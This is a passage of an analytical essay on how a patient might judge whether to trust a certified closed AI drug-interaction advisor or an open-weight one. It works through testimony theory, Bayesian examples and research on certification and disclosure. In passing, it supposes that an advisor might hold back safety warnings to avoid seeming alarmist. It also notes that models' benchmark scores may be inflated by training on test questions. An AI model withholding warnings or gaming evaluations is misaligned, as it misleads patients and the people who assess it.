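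Defenders of openness can reply that the possibility of inspection makes developers more careful. O'Neill agrees that transparency creates some incentive to meet expected standards, but does not think it is enough. A developer who doubts that anyone will check has little to fear, so the deterrent works only if outsiders check often enough to catch some developers. It also does little to prevent honest mistakes, which nobody is trying to conceal.

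A better reply is that openness helps after something has gone wrong. If several people fall ill after following Advisor B's advice, a hospital can download the same version, ask it the same questions and find out whether other patients are at risk. With a closed system, the hospital has to rely on the company to investigate itself, or on the certifier if its contract lets it investigate. Openness gives no assurance to the patient asking tonight, but it should reduce the harm to people who ask later.

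Being open to examination should therefore do little to change her trust in Advisor B unless outsiders have actually examined it. She needs to know that named outsiders with no stake in Advisor B tested it on questions like hers, and what they found. Such a report contains much the same information as a good certificate, but no single body controls who may write one, and anyone who doubts it can repeat the work. She must also be using the version they tested. If she uses Advisor B through a website rather than running it herself, she is trusting the site's owner about the version, much as she would trust the company behind Advisor A.

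### The capability gap

Closed models are still the strongest, and someone who insists on openness may get worse answers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each major open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general measure of capability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best closed one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private, but the patient could not have used those.

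Other estimates are similar or somewhat larger. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, roughly the difference in capability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public but eight to ten months when they were secret. One possible reason is that some developers train, deliberately or not, on public test questions. Advisor B's published scores may therefore overstate its ability, which is another reason for outsiders to test it on their own questions.

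The gap is unlikely to close soon. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep becoming able to do new and more valuable tasks.

But Kimi may still be safe enough for the patient to use, even though it lags the best closed models by three months. The best closed models available in early September scored about what Kimi scored in December. If she would have been content to ask one of them then, the lag is a poor reason to refuse an equally capable open model now. Advisor A may lag too, because a certifier has to test a fixed version. If certification takes six months, a newly certified system could be further behind the best closed models than Kimi is.

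For short factual questions, the gap between the two kinds of model may matter little. Mozilla says that either kind can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. But its figures draw on a measure of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and a patient needs far better odds. She would want to know how often each advisor is wrong about drug combinations, which neither a general index nor a lag in months measures.

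If those error rates were known, they would show how much inspection has to achieve. Let *a* be Advisor A's error rate and *b* Advisor B's, with *b* the higher. Outside examination makes up for the gap if it leads to the correction of at least

1 − *a*/*b*

of B's errors, or warns users away from them. If A is wrong about 2% of drug pairs and B about 3%, examiners need to deal with a third of B's errors. They might manage this if the errors cluster in one group, such as people with kidney disease. If B is wrong about 10%, they need to deal with four-fifths, and she should choose A unless she has some other reason to doubt it. By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need nearly 4,000 questions for each advisor to tell an error rate of 2% from one of 3%.

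## The view that people should go by reputation and by professionals they trust

Most people in the patient's position would not try to compare error rates. They would ask a doctor or pharmacist which advisor is any good, or use the one they had heard of. Some philosophers think that relying on other people in this way is the rational thing to do.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from beliefs he holds without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He thinks such a belief can be rational if the believer has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it, even if the believer doesn't understand those reasons. If people had to understand them, he argues, they would become less rational as their culture learned more, since each person would grasp a smaller share of what was known.

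Hardwig also thinks that trying to escape this dependence usually makes matters worse. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through for himself would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient whose doctors disagree should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on the problem. On this view, the patient with the two tablets gains nothing by spending her evening on Advisor B's test results.

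She can, however, ask around. Hardwig's example is a man whose doctor refers him to a cardiologist, and who asks other physicians in town which cardiologists are good. This adds a link to the formula, because B now relies on C's opinion of A. For the patient, C could be her pharmacist and A the AI advisor. Hardwig adds that even a lesser expert's opinion will be better than the layperson's own. This is less reassuring when the expert is recommending an AI system, because her doctor may know no more than she does about Advisor A, despite knowing far more about drugs.

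Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it was obtained. A pharmacist who recommends an AI advisor hasn't read its weights either. He is a layperson about the system, and his recommendation is only as good as what he has learned from watching it work or from people who tested it.

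Hardwig accepts several reasons for refusing to defer to an expert. The expert may have a stake in the matter, be lying, be unwilling to admit a mistake, or be covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument and will discover a colleague's bias.

### Judging the person who recommends

Hardwig says little about how laypeople should choose whom to trust. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson, 2011) offers criteria meant for anyone with a high-school education and web access. They concern expertise, honesty and what Anderson calls epistemic responsibility, which means answering to other people who know the field.

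She ranks expertise on a ladder from laypeople, through people with degrees in distant subjects, to active researchers and finally the leaders of the field. The weight of a person's word rises steeply near the top. The ladder is useful as a warning about famous endorsers, since a celebrated computer scientist may rank near the bottom on drug safety. But it suits general scientific claims better than products. A hospital pharmacist who has never published anything may have checked hundreds of Advisor B's answers, and the results of those checks are closer to what the patient needs to know.

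Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, selective use of data and a history of misleading statements. Signs of irresponsibility include hiding data for no good reason and describing methods too vaguely for anyone to repeat the work. The signs of irresponsibility count against Advisor A's maker, unless commercial secrecy is a good reason.

Another sign is whether someone responds to criticism, which a listener can judge without technical knowledge. Anderson imagines someone who denies evolution and says that no transitional fossils exist. A palaeontologist lists a series of them leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that he has not replied. The patient could use the same test on a company. Suppose a hospital reports that Advisor A misses interactions in people with kidney disease. If the company answers that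 its product is "clinically validated", it has ignored the report. If it answers that the hospital used an old version, it has at least addressed the report, though she can't tell whether the answer is true.

Anderson applies her criteria to climate change and finds them easy to use. The first results of a web search lead to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and to a survey of published papers in which 75% accepted human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. The patient will find nothing comparable about a particular AI product, and Anderson advises suspending judgment when experts have not reached a consensus. Her example also shows that people may not use evidence they could easily find. When she wrote, American opinion on climate was well out of line with the experts', which she blames on irresponsible media, social circles divided by party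 and people's distrust of experts whose findings are inconvenient to their values.

### When a recommendation adds something

Vouching means that a practitioner personally recommends an advisor to someone who relies on that practitioner. The patient's pharmacist can do this well because, unlike her, he can check an answer about two drugs against a reference work. Each time a customer shows him an advisor's answer, he learns whether it was right.

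A pharmacist's experience with a few cases can help rule out a bad advisor, but it can't rank two good ones. Suppose he has checked 20 of Advisor B's answers and found no mistakes. The chance of this is about 67% (0.98²⁰) if B is wrong about 2% of drug pairs, and about 12% if it is wrong about 10%, so the clean record is 5.5 times as likely from the better advisor. But the same record is only 1.2 times as likely at an error rate of 2% as at 3%, so it does little to distinguish between those two rates.

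His customers also have to resemble her. If he works near a university and most of them are healthy students, his 20 answers are weak evidence of how well the advisor handles a patient with failing kidneys. And he needs to have checked the answers, because a doctor who has used Advisor A for a year and "never had a problem" may not have been in a position to notice one.

The pharmacist will see the patient again, and he could lose her business, or in a bad case his licence, if he sends her to a dangerous advisor. Someone recommending an app in a video risks much less, so the pharmacist's recommendation deserves more trust. Payment from the maker is an obvious reason to doubt a recommendation, but Goldman points out that novices find it harder to spot a bias shared by a whole profession. Pharmacists may share a bias against AI advisors, which could take over some of their work. A pharmacist's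 recommendation of one should therefore count for more than his warning, because it goes against his interest.

Often a recommendation adds no information beyond the certificate. If a pharmacist recommends 90% of certified advisors, whether they are good or bad, then his recommendation of Advisor A tells a patient nothing she didn't learn from the label. If instead he recommends 80% of the good certified advisors and 30% of the bad ones, he is about 2.7 times as likely to recommend a good one as a bad one, so his recommendation is evidence that Advisor A is good. The patient can find out which kind of pharmacist he is by asking how he knows. If he answers "It's certified" or "the company's rep showed us," she can discount his recommendation without knowing anything about drugs or software.

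### Whether recommendations change what people choose

Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, gave 2,675 Americans a written scenario in which they had to choose between a clinic that used AI for diagnosis and one with a human specialist, and 47% chose AI. In some versions, assigned at random, the patient's own primary care doctor presented AI as the established and recommended choice. This multiplied the odds of choosing AI by 1.25, which would raise a 47% share to about 53%. When the doctor explained that the AI had proved more accurate than specialists, the odds rose by a factor of 1.48, which would raise the same share to about 57%.

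A doctor's endorsement therefore changes some people's choices, though most would have chosen the same way without it. The choice was hypothetical, however, and the larger effect came from a claim about tested performance, relayed by a person the patient trusted. The experiment did not compare doctors who had tried the AI with doctors who had only read the brochure, so it does not show whether people can tell an informed endorsement from an uninformed one.

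Other work suggests that labeling text as a professional's can raise trust even when the label is false. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed people health information written by either a human professional or a language model, with a label naming one or the other. Participants did not know that some of the labels were false. In an online survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40, participants put more trust in text labeled "human professional", whoever had written it. They also trusted the language model's text more than the professional's. Participants only rated their trust, and the label named a supposed author rather than someone recommending a tool. But if the same holds for recommendations, a company has a strong motive to hire doctors to appear beside its product.

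### Ratings, brands and leaderboards

Reputation pools other people's experiences without anyone in particular vouching for them. It works well for restaurants, because diners know whether they enjoyed the meal. Reputation is a weaker guide to credence goods such as advice about drug combinations, because most people who rate the advice don't know whether it was right.

Suppose 500 of an advisor's 10,000 users ask about a dangerous pair of drugs, and it wrongly reassures 50 of them. If one in ten of those 50 falls ill and traces the illness to the advice, five people have grounds for a bad review. An advisor that made half as many of these mistakes would get two or three such reviews, and nobody could see that difference among thousands of ratings for speed and friendliness. A cautious advisor might even score worse, since people probably won't like hearing that they can't take a new drug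 tonight.

Economists have studied how well reputation keeps sellers honest when they know more than buyers about what buyers need. In the standard experiment, which *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* repeats with AI agents as buyers and sellers, each buyer has a big or a small problem, and only the seller can tell which. An expensive treatment solves either problem and a cheap one solves only the small one, so a seller can profit by giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. In some versions, buyers can recognise a seller who let them down in one of the 16 rounds and choose another in the next.

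Theory predicts that reputation will not help if everyone knows when the game ends. A selfish seller will cheat in the last round because there is no future business to protect. Buyers expect this however the seller behaves in the round before, so honesty in that round earns nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the simulations, where the agents were copies of GPT-5.1, reputation had small and mixed effects. It often reduced undertreatment and overcharging slightly but increased unnecessary treatment. Reputation has helped more consistently in experiments with people. But even the simulated buyers had an advantage over the patient, because they learned their payoff after each round and so knew whether the treatment had worked.

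Reputation has more force in practice because real businesses seldom know when they will close. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, cite work by Fong and Liu in which a seller's reputation makes an efficient market possible over repeated dealings, though not in a single encounter. They also cite a result by Ely and Välimäki that if bad experts always recommend the serious treatment, good experts have a reason to avoid recommending it so they don't look like the bad ones, which can harm clients. Similarly, an AI advisor might hold back a warning if its maker worried about seeming alarmist.

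The patient can learn more from experience about her pharmacist than about the AI advisor. She has known him for years and has seen how good his judgment is on many matters. The advisor's brand may be just as old, but the company can replace the model behind it every few months. The brand's reputation may also come from other products, such as a search engine or an office suite. That reputation is still worth something, because a large company has more to lose from a scandal than an unknown one, if someone uncovers it.

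Public leaderboards combine scattered opinions by collecting many votes under fixed rules. On the best known, Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

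If a company chooses the best of 27 equally good versions whose scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the company gains about 20 points without improving anything. Stricter rules could stop this, but people would still be voting for the answer they found more appealing, whether or not it was correct. Most voters are laypeople on most questions, and the participants in the study by Sun and colleagues preferred the language model's text without any means of checking it.

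### Whether ten endorsers are better than one

The patient may hear the same recommendation from her doctor, her pharmacist and a patients' group. People disagree about how much the second and third recommendations add to the first.

Goldman applies the same rule to endorsers as to copied answers, so an endorser who merely echoes another adds no further support. His examples are a guru with slavish followers and a rumour heard from four people who all accepted it uncritically. A small group of experts who think for themselves can therefore outweigh a large group who don't. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

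Coady calls this the non-independence principle and rejects it. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain his objection with the example of a weather forecaster whose neighbours know nothing about meteorology and believe whatever she forecasts. But the neighbours have followed her forecasts for years and know how often she was right, so they may be good judges of forecasters. A newcomer who learns that they all rely on her therefore has more reason to believe tomorrow's forecast.

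The philosopher Jennifer Lackey reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, which Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* with an example where Chad copies an exam answer from Beth. If Chad first considered whether Beth was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is. If he would have copied from anybody, his answer is worthless as evidence. Lackey says this is because he is irrational, so no special principle about dependence is needed to explain it.

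Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how they strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. One woman, Dawn, uses an equally reliable method based on head movements. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely. The millions' verdicts count as one because they all use the same method, even though they may never have met and each has good grounds for using it.

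Barnett concludes that agreement is new evidence only to someone who could not have predicted it. The patient learns something from her doctor's endorsement if he might have refused to give it, but not if she knew beforehand that he would endorse whatever the pharmacist endorsed. This also explains what is right in Lackey's example, where Chad checks Beth's ability before copying her answer. His matching answer is useful because it shows that she passed his check, so someone who already knew she had passed would learn nothing more from it.

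Applied to certificates, this brings Goldman and Coady closer together than they appear. Suppose the patient is 70% confident that Advisor A's certifier is competent. Her pharmacist knows certifiers, always defers to competent ones and sees through an incompetent one half the time. If he goes by this certifier's label, her confidence in the certifier should rise to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 82%.

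A doctor with the same skill who looked into the certifier separately would raise it to about 90%, while one who simply asked the pharmacist would leave it at 82%. Coady is right that the pharmacist adds something, even though the pharmacist never tested the advisor. Because the pharmacist might have declined to defer, his agreement is more likely when the advisor is good than when it is bad, which is the condition Goldman sets. However many people vouch for the certifier, though, the patient can't become surer of Advisor A than she would be if she knew that the certifier was competent.

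Hundreds of pharmacists may recommend Advisor B in good faith after separately running the same public test, which would be closer to Barnett's chicken example. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes experts who decide autonomously from experts who have different perspectives, and values both kinds of independence. These pharmacists would have only the first kind. A kidney specialist and a patients' group that collects reports of harm would add more than another hundred pharmacists.

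It is unclear whether people, left to themselves, give less weight to opinions that are not independent. *Social influence and informational independence* describes two earlier experiments, one in which participants did so and one in which they ignored the difference. A patient who hears of Advisor A from her doctor, her pharmacist and her sister may feel that three people have vouched for it, even though all three saw the same label.

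## A calculation that shows where the views part

If everyone who recommends Advisor A is going by its label, the patient needs to know how much evidence the label itself provides. She can calculate this from estimates of a few quantities using Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule also lets her compare certificates, openness and recommendations on the same scale. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real certifier or advisor.

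### The certificate as a test

Suppose 1,000 advisors answer questions about drug combinations, and half of them are good, meaning safe enough for a layperson to follow. Developers choose whether to apply for a certificate, and 60% of those with good advisors apply, compared with 50% of those with bad ones. The certifier passes 90% of the good applicants and 30% of the bad.

Of the 500 good advisors, 300 apply and 270 pass. Of the 500 bad ones, 250 apply and 75 pass. That makes 345 certified advisors, 270 of them good, so the probability that a certified advisor is good is 270/345, or 0.78. Of the 655 without a certificate, 230 are good, a probability of 0.35. The 0.78 differs from the 90% pass rate among good applicants, with which it is easily confused, because it also depends on how many bad applicants pass.

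Bayes' rule reaches the same result without the head count. It works with odds, here the number of good advisors for each bad one:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is from a good advisor than from a bad one. For the certificate it is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.3) = 3.6.

The odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 3.6 to 1, which is a probability of 3.6/4.6, or about 0.78. The 3.6 is the product of 1.2 for who applies and 3 for who passes, so most of this label's value comes from the test.

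A test with a ratio of 3 is not very demanding. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) models an imperfect certifier as one that sometimes identifies a product's quality correctly and otherwise draws a result at random from the qualities on the market. If such a certifier judged half of its applicants correctly and tossed a coin for the rest, it would pass 75% of the good ones and 25% of the bad, a ratio of 3. Someone who knows only that an advisor passed would learn as much from this certifier as from the one in the example.

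The share of good advisors on the market matters as much as the test. If only one in ten were good, a certified advisor would be good with probability 0.29. If nine in ten were good, that probability would be 0.97, and even an uncertified advisor would be good with probability 0.83. A patient who reads only the label cannot tell which of these markets she is in.

A recommendation adds another factor to the calculation. The pharmacist in the earlier example is about 2.7 times as likely to recommend a good certified advisor as a bad one, so the pharmacist's recommendation raises the probability that Advisor A is good from 0.78 to 0.91.

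### No bad news about an open advisor

Advisor B has no certificate, so the patient starts from 0.35. But outsiders can look for faults in it, and she has heard of none. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) defines precisely when that should encourage her. News is good if it becomes more likely as the quality of the thing in question rises, and neutral if it is equally likely whatever the quality. One of his examples is a system with an unknown failure rate, for which "a period without failure is good news".

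Let *x* be the chance that, if Advisor B is bad, outsiders examine it, find the flaw, and the news reaches the patient. Suppose also that nobody raises false alarms about good advisors. A good advisor then always leaves her with no bad news, and a bad one does so with probability 1 − *x*. Hearing nothing multiplies the odds by

1 / (1 − *x*).

If *x* is 0.10, the probability that Advisor B is good rises from 0.35 to only about 0.38. *x* must reach 0.46 to offset the missing certificate and bring that probability back to 0.5, and 0.85 to match Advisor A's 0.78. The 0.85 threshold does not depend on the share of good advisors on the market, because that share affects the odds for both advisors equally.

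An *x* of 0.85 is hard to reach because *x* is the product of three chances: that somebody competent looks, that they find the flaw, and that she hears about it. If the three were equal, each would have to be about 95%. With the ten examiners of the earlier example, whose findings reach her half the time, *x* is about 0.45 and Advisor B reaches 0.49.

She would learn more from a favourable report than from silence. Suppose an outside group tests Advisor B on its own initiative, with a test as strict as the certifier's. A pass multiplies the odds by 3 and raises her probability for B from 0.35 to 0.62. Silence would have that effect only if *x* were two-thirds. A defender of openness should therefore care a lot about published findings, including those that report no problem.

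A developer's choice to publish its system may itself be evidence that the developer is good. The calculation so far assumes that good and bad developers are equally likely to publish. If 30% of good ones and 20% of bad ones do, perhaps because the bad ones fear exposure, the odds rise by half, and with *x* at 0.10 Advisor B reaches 0.47. But developers also publish for reasons unrelated to safety, such as attracting programmers, which would bring the two rates closer together.

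### When the worse advisors apply

Suppose instead that 30% of good advisors and 60% of bad ones apply for the certificate, and that the certifier has become lax, passing 90% of the good applicants and 70% of the bad. Of the 500 good advisors, 135 are certified, as are 210 of the 500 bad ones. A certified advisor is now good with probability 0.39 and an uncertified one with probability 0.56, so the patient would do better to choose an uncertified one.

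This is adverse selection, in which the worse sellers are the most eager to get a signal of quality. She could not spot it by looking at the market, because there are still 345 certified advisors.

The reversal needs both changes. With the new applicants but the old, stricter test, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a certified advisor is good with probability 0.60. With the old applicants and the lax test, the figure is 0.61. Either fault alone leaves a weak label that still points the right way. In general, a certificate counts in an advisor's favour only if

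(good advisors' application rate / bad advisors' application rate) × (good pass rate / bad pass rate) > 1.

Developers of bad advisors can have a stronger incentive to seek certification than developers of good ones. Suppose applying for a certificate costs $50,000. A well-known developer of a good advisor might gain only $40,000 in extra business from the label, because its customers already trust it. An unknown developer of a bad advisor might gain $100,000. Under the lax test, the good developer expects 0.9 × $40,000 = $36,000 and stays away, while the bad one expects 0.7 × $100,000 = $70,000 and applies. Under the strict test, the bad developer expects only 0.3 × $100,000 = $30,000, so it stays away too. A lax test therefore does harm by attracting bad applicants as well as by passing them.

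Sellers may not press for stricter certification. In Shapiro and Vu's laboratory experiments, pairs of sellers competing for buyers who could not observe quality earned more when certification was noisy than when it was accurate. The gain was modest when products varied widely in quality and sizeable when they were similar. Accurate certificates led to harder price competition, while noisy ones made similar products look different. The products were abstract and no buyer's health was at stake, but the results are a reason to doubt that an industry will demand accuracy from its own certifiers. How often real certificates attract the worse applicants is an empirical question.

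### What a missing certificate means

In the main example, the patient's confidence in Advisor B fell from 0.5 to 0.35 only because B had no certificate. A famous argument in economics implies that it should have fallen much further.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because buyers can count. If he says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Because buyers reason this way, the seller does best to state the true number. Milgrom reached the same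 result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify them. The buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable.

Economists call the process unravelling. Suppose five advisors are worth $50, $60, $70, $80 and $90 a month to users, who cannot tell them apart and will pay the average, $70. If certification is free and reveals the true value, the $90 advisor gets certified. The average of the rest drops to $65, so the $80 advisor gets certified, and then the $70 and $60 advisors do too. Only the $50 advisor remains uncertified, so users can infer that it is the worst. If this described the market for AI advisors, the patient should refuse Advisor B outright.

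A fee stops the process partway. If certification costs each developer $12 a month, the $90 and $80 advisors are still worth certifying. The $70 advisor would bring in only $58 after the fee, but $60, the average of the three that remain, if left uncertified. An uncertified advisor might now be any of those three. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, credit this result to work by Grossman and Hart and by Jovanovic. They add that full unravelling also requires sellers to know their own quality, and buyers to know the range of quality on offer and draw the right conclusion from silence. They also report reasons why even a good seller might stay quiet. Its buyers may not have heard of the rating or may not understand it, the standard may be unclear, or the seller may fear having to report a worse result later. That fear would be reasonable for a developer that replaces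 its model every few months.

However, the patient cannot conclude from a certificate's price alone that its absence isn't a bad sign. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) study firms that pay to disclose their value to investors who read the disclosure imperfectly. A mediocre firm gains from disclosing because investors partly confuse it with better firms that have also disclosed, whereas if it stayed silent they would take it for one of the worst. So when costs are small, every firm may disclose. When costs are larger, the model has two possible outcomes, and in the one with more disclosure, raising the cost increases disclosure further. But the model assumes that the audience draws exact inferences from silence, and people often don't.

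Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player decided whether to reveal private information to another. The theory predicts that all informed players except those with the least favourable information will disclose it, but in the experiment informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough when information was withheld, unless they received repeated feedback, which a patient asking about drugs seldom gets.

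Real sellers don't behave exactly as the theory predicts. In 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced restaurant hygiene grades and let restaurants decide whether to post them. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of subsequent inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants withheld their grades on purpose, as if they had no need to prove themselves. A missing grade therefore indicated worse results on average, even though some of the best restaurants didn't post theirs.

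It matters whether Advisor B failed the test or never took it. In the main example, 205 advisors fail, of which 30 are good, so a failed applicant is good with probability 0.15. Another 450 never apply, of which 200 are good, so the probability for them is 0.44. The figure of 0.35 is the average across both groups. If the patient knew that Advisor B's developer had never applied, she would have little reason to lower her estimate that it is good, and a favourable outside report would then raise that estimate to 0.71, close to Advisor A's 0.78. Certifiers could help her by publishing the names of the advisors they refuse.

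How common the certificate is matters even more. If only 6% of good advisors and 5% of bad ones applied, the likelihood ratio of a certificate would still be 3.6, but an advisor without one would be good with probability 0.49, almost the same as one picked at random. If every developer applied, that probability would be 0.13.

Certificates for medical AI are closer to rare than common. According to a 2026 headline on the website of URAC, an American health care accreditor, eight organisations had its health care AI accreditation. That year Healthcare Dive reported on the first health system to earn a certification in responsible AI use from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the Joint Commission's programme assesses how organisations govern AI and does not certify individual products. Advisor B could not have obtained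 this certification however good it was, so lacking it is not evidence for or against B's quality.

Sceptical reasoning also applies to Advisor A, whose company keeps its test results private even though it could easily tell users the score. If the pass mark was 90% and the company said only that its product passed, Grossman's buyer would infer a score of 90%, just as "at least six" meant six. Suppose companies published the scores of half the good certified advisors and none of the bad ones. A certified advisor with no published score would then have a 0.64 chance of being good, rather than 0.78. The company might reply that detailed results would help its competitors, but that is a better excuse for withholding the test questions than for withholding one number.

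Patients still have reason to be suspicious if Advisor B's developer publishes only some results. As Erlei and colleagues note, AI suppliers can advertise favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. If the developer published ten test scores but none for people with kidney disease, a patient with kidney disease should assume that the missing score would not have impressed her. Most patients will not notice the gap, because test results for an AI advisor are often hard to explain to them. In Grossman's own example, a doctor can easily name his medical school, but he might have to give the patient four years of medical training to explain his contribution to research on ulcers.

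### How the stakes change the choice

A 0.78 probability that an advisor is good may be high enough for one question and far too low for another. The table compares the patient's three options: pay $5 to ask Advisor A, ask Advisor B for free, or wait until the pharmacy opens, an inconvenience she values at $20. The probability of being good is 0.78 for A and 0.38 for B. Following a good advisor brings no loss beyond the fee. The loss from following a bad one is an average that includes the times its advice happens to be right.

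| Question | Loss from following a bad advisor | Expected cost of asking A | Expected cost of asking B | Cost of waiting | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should she take a vitamin pill with food? | $5 | $6 | $3 | $20 | Ask B |
| Can she add a hay fever tablet that might make her drowsy? | $50 | $16 | $31 | $20 | Ask A |
| Can she add a tablet that might cause serious bleeding? | $5,000 | $1,092 | $3,122 | $20 | Wait |

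The expected cost for Advisor A in the middle row is the $5 fee plus a 22% chance of losing $50. If both advisors were free, A would be the better one to ask however much was at stake, because it is more likely to be good. The fee makes B the better choice when the possible loss is small, and whether either is worth asking depends on the size of that loss.

On these numbers, paying for Advisor A is the best choice only when a bad advisor would cost the patient between about $12 and $69. Below that range the certificate isn't worth the fee, and above it the certificate isn't strong enough evidence to justify following A. Following A about the bleeding risk would be worthwhile only if she were 99.7% sure that A was good. Starting from even odds, that takes a likelihood ratio of about 330, and the certificate's is 3.6.

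If the new tablet is an antibiotic for a worsening infection, the harm to her from a night's delay might far exceed $20, and an advisor with a fairly modest chance of being good could be worth following. The fee can also change. In Hu and Lei's model, an expert sets his own prices and may or may not be under monitoring that forces him to report honestly. Once clients consider monitoring likely enough, he charges so much that they gain nothing from his services, however honest he is. Advisor A's company could similarly raise its fee for the hay fever question from $5 to about $9 before the patient would do better to wait. At that fee, the company would get nearly all the benefit of the label.

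### What the views disagree about

Someone who trusts certificates and someone who trusts openness can both accept every step above and still choose different advisors, because they would put different numbers into it. The disputed quantities are these:

- How much more often good developers apply for certificates than bad ones do. If the ratio is well below one, even a fairly strict test may not rescue the label.
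- How much more often good applicants pass. The case for tested performance needs a high ratio on the questions that patients actually ask, and certifiers who can afford to fail a paying customer.
- The value of *x*. Defenders of openness need outsiders to look, to find what matters, and to reach people who don't read technical reports.
- How much a practitioner's recommendation adds to a label that the practitioner has also seen.
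- How closely people's behaviour follows the evidence. A label that deserves 0.78 does harm if people treat it as 0.99, and a missing one does harm if they take it for proof of danger or fail to notice it.
- How quickly a user's own experience corrects a mistaken first impression, given that most errors about drug interactions never come to her attention.
- How often two advisors make the same mistake, which determines what she gains by asking both.

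## Whether certificates pick out better advisors

AI certificates are too new for anyone to know whether certified advisors have harmed fewer people than uncertified ones. But researchers have compared older certificates for websites, factories and hospitals with separate measures of quality, and in one case having a certificate predicted lower quality.

### A seal that marked the worse websites

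In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, which displayed them on their sign-up and checkout pages. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with seals were better than the rest, using a measure of quality from SiteAdvisor. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites, entered a new email address in every sign-up form, and counted the messages each address received. It also installed every program the sites offered on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

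Among about half a million of the most visited sites, 924 had the TRUSTe seal. SiteAdvisor's tests found 50 of them untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of the sites without the seal. A trustworthy site was therefore only 0.45 times as likely as an untrustworthy one to have the seal, so careful visitors should have become slightly warier when they saw it. The difference remained after adjusting for how popular a site was and whether it was commercial, and it also held among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail such tests. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), a later version of the work, reports the same finding. Because about 95% of the sites with the seal were fine, a visitor would have needed statistics to notice the difference.

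The 0.45 reflects both who applied and who passed, and Edelman's data cannot separate the two. TRUSTe's test appears to have been weak. It relied mainly on what applicants reported about their own practices, and TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. After January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints from users and concluded that none required any member to change anything.

TRUSTe's rules also left out much of what users cared about. They did not restrict downloads or the number of emails a site could send, so a site could send people hundreds of messages a week and keep its seal. Visitors seem to have read the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and for that purpose it was misleading. TRUSTe may not have been careless in certifying these sites, since Edelman arguably judged them by a standard that TRUSTe never claimed to apply.

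TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are consistent with Edelman's result if the sites that applied started out much worse than average.

In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 members, none of them untrustworthy by Edelman's measure. By January 2006 it had 1,554, of which 3.4% were untrustworthy. (The 5.4% above covers only members among the most visited sites.) Edelman had no record of how the sites behaved in earlier years and assumed they had behaved as they did later, so this trend is less certain than the comparison above. A plausible explanation is that reputable companies founded the scheme, users came to trust the seal because of them, and that trust made the seal worth buying for sites with worse practices. A patient who trusts an AI label because a famous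 hospital system was among the first to earn it could make the same mistake.

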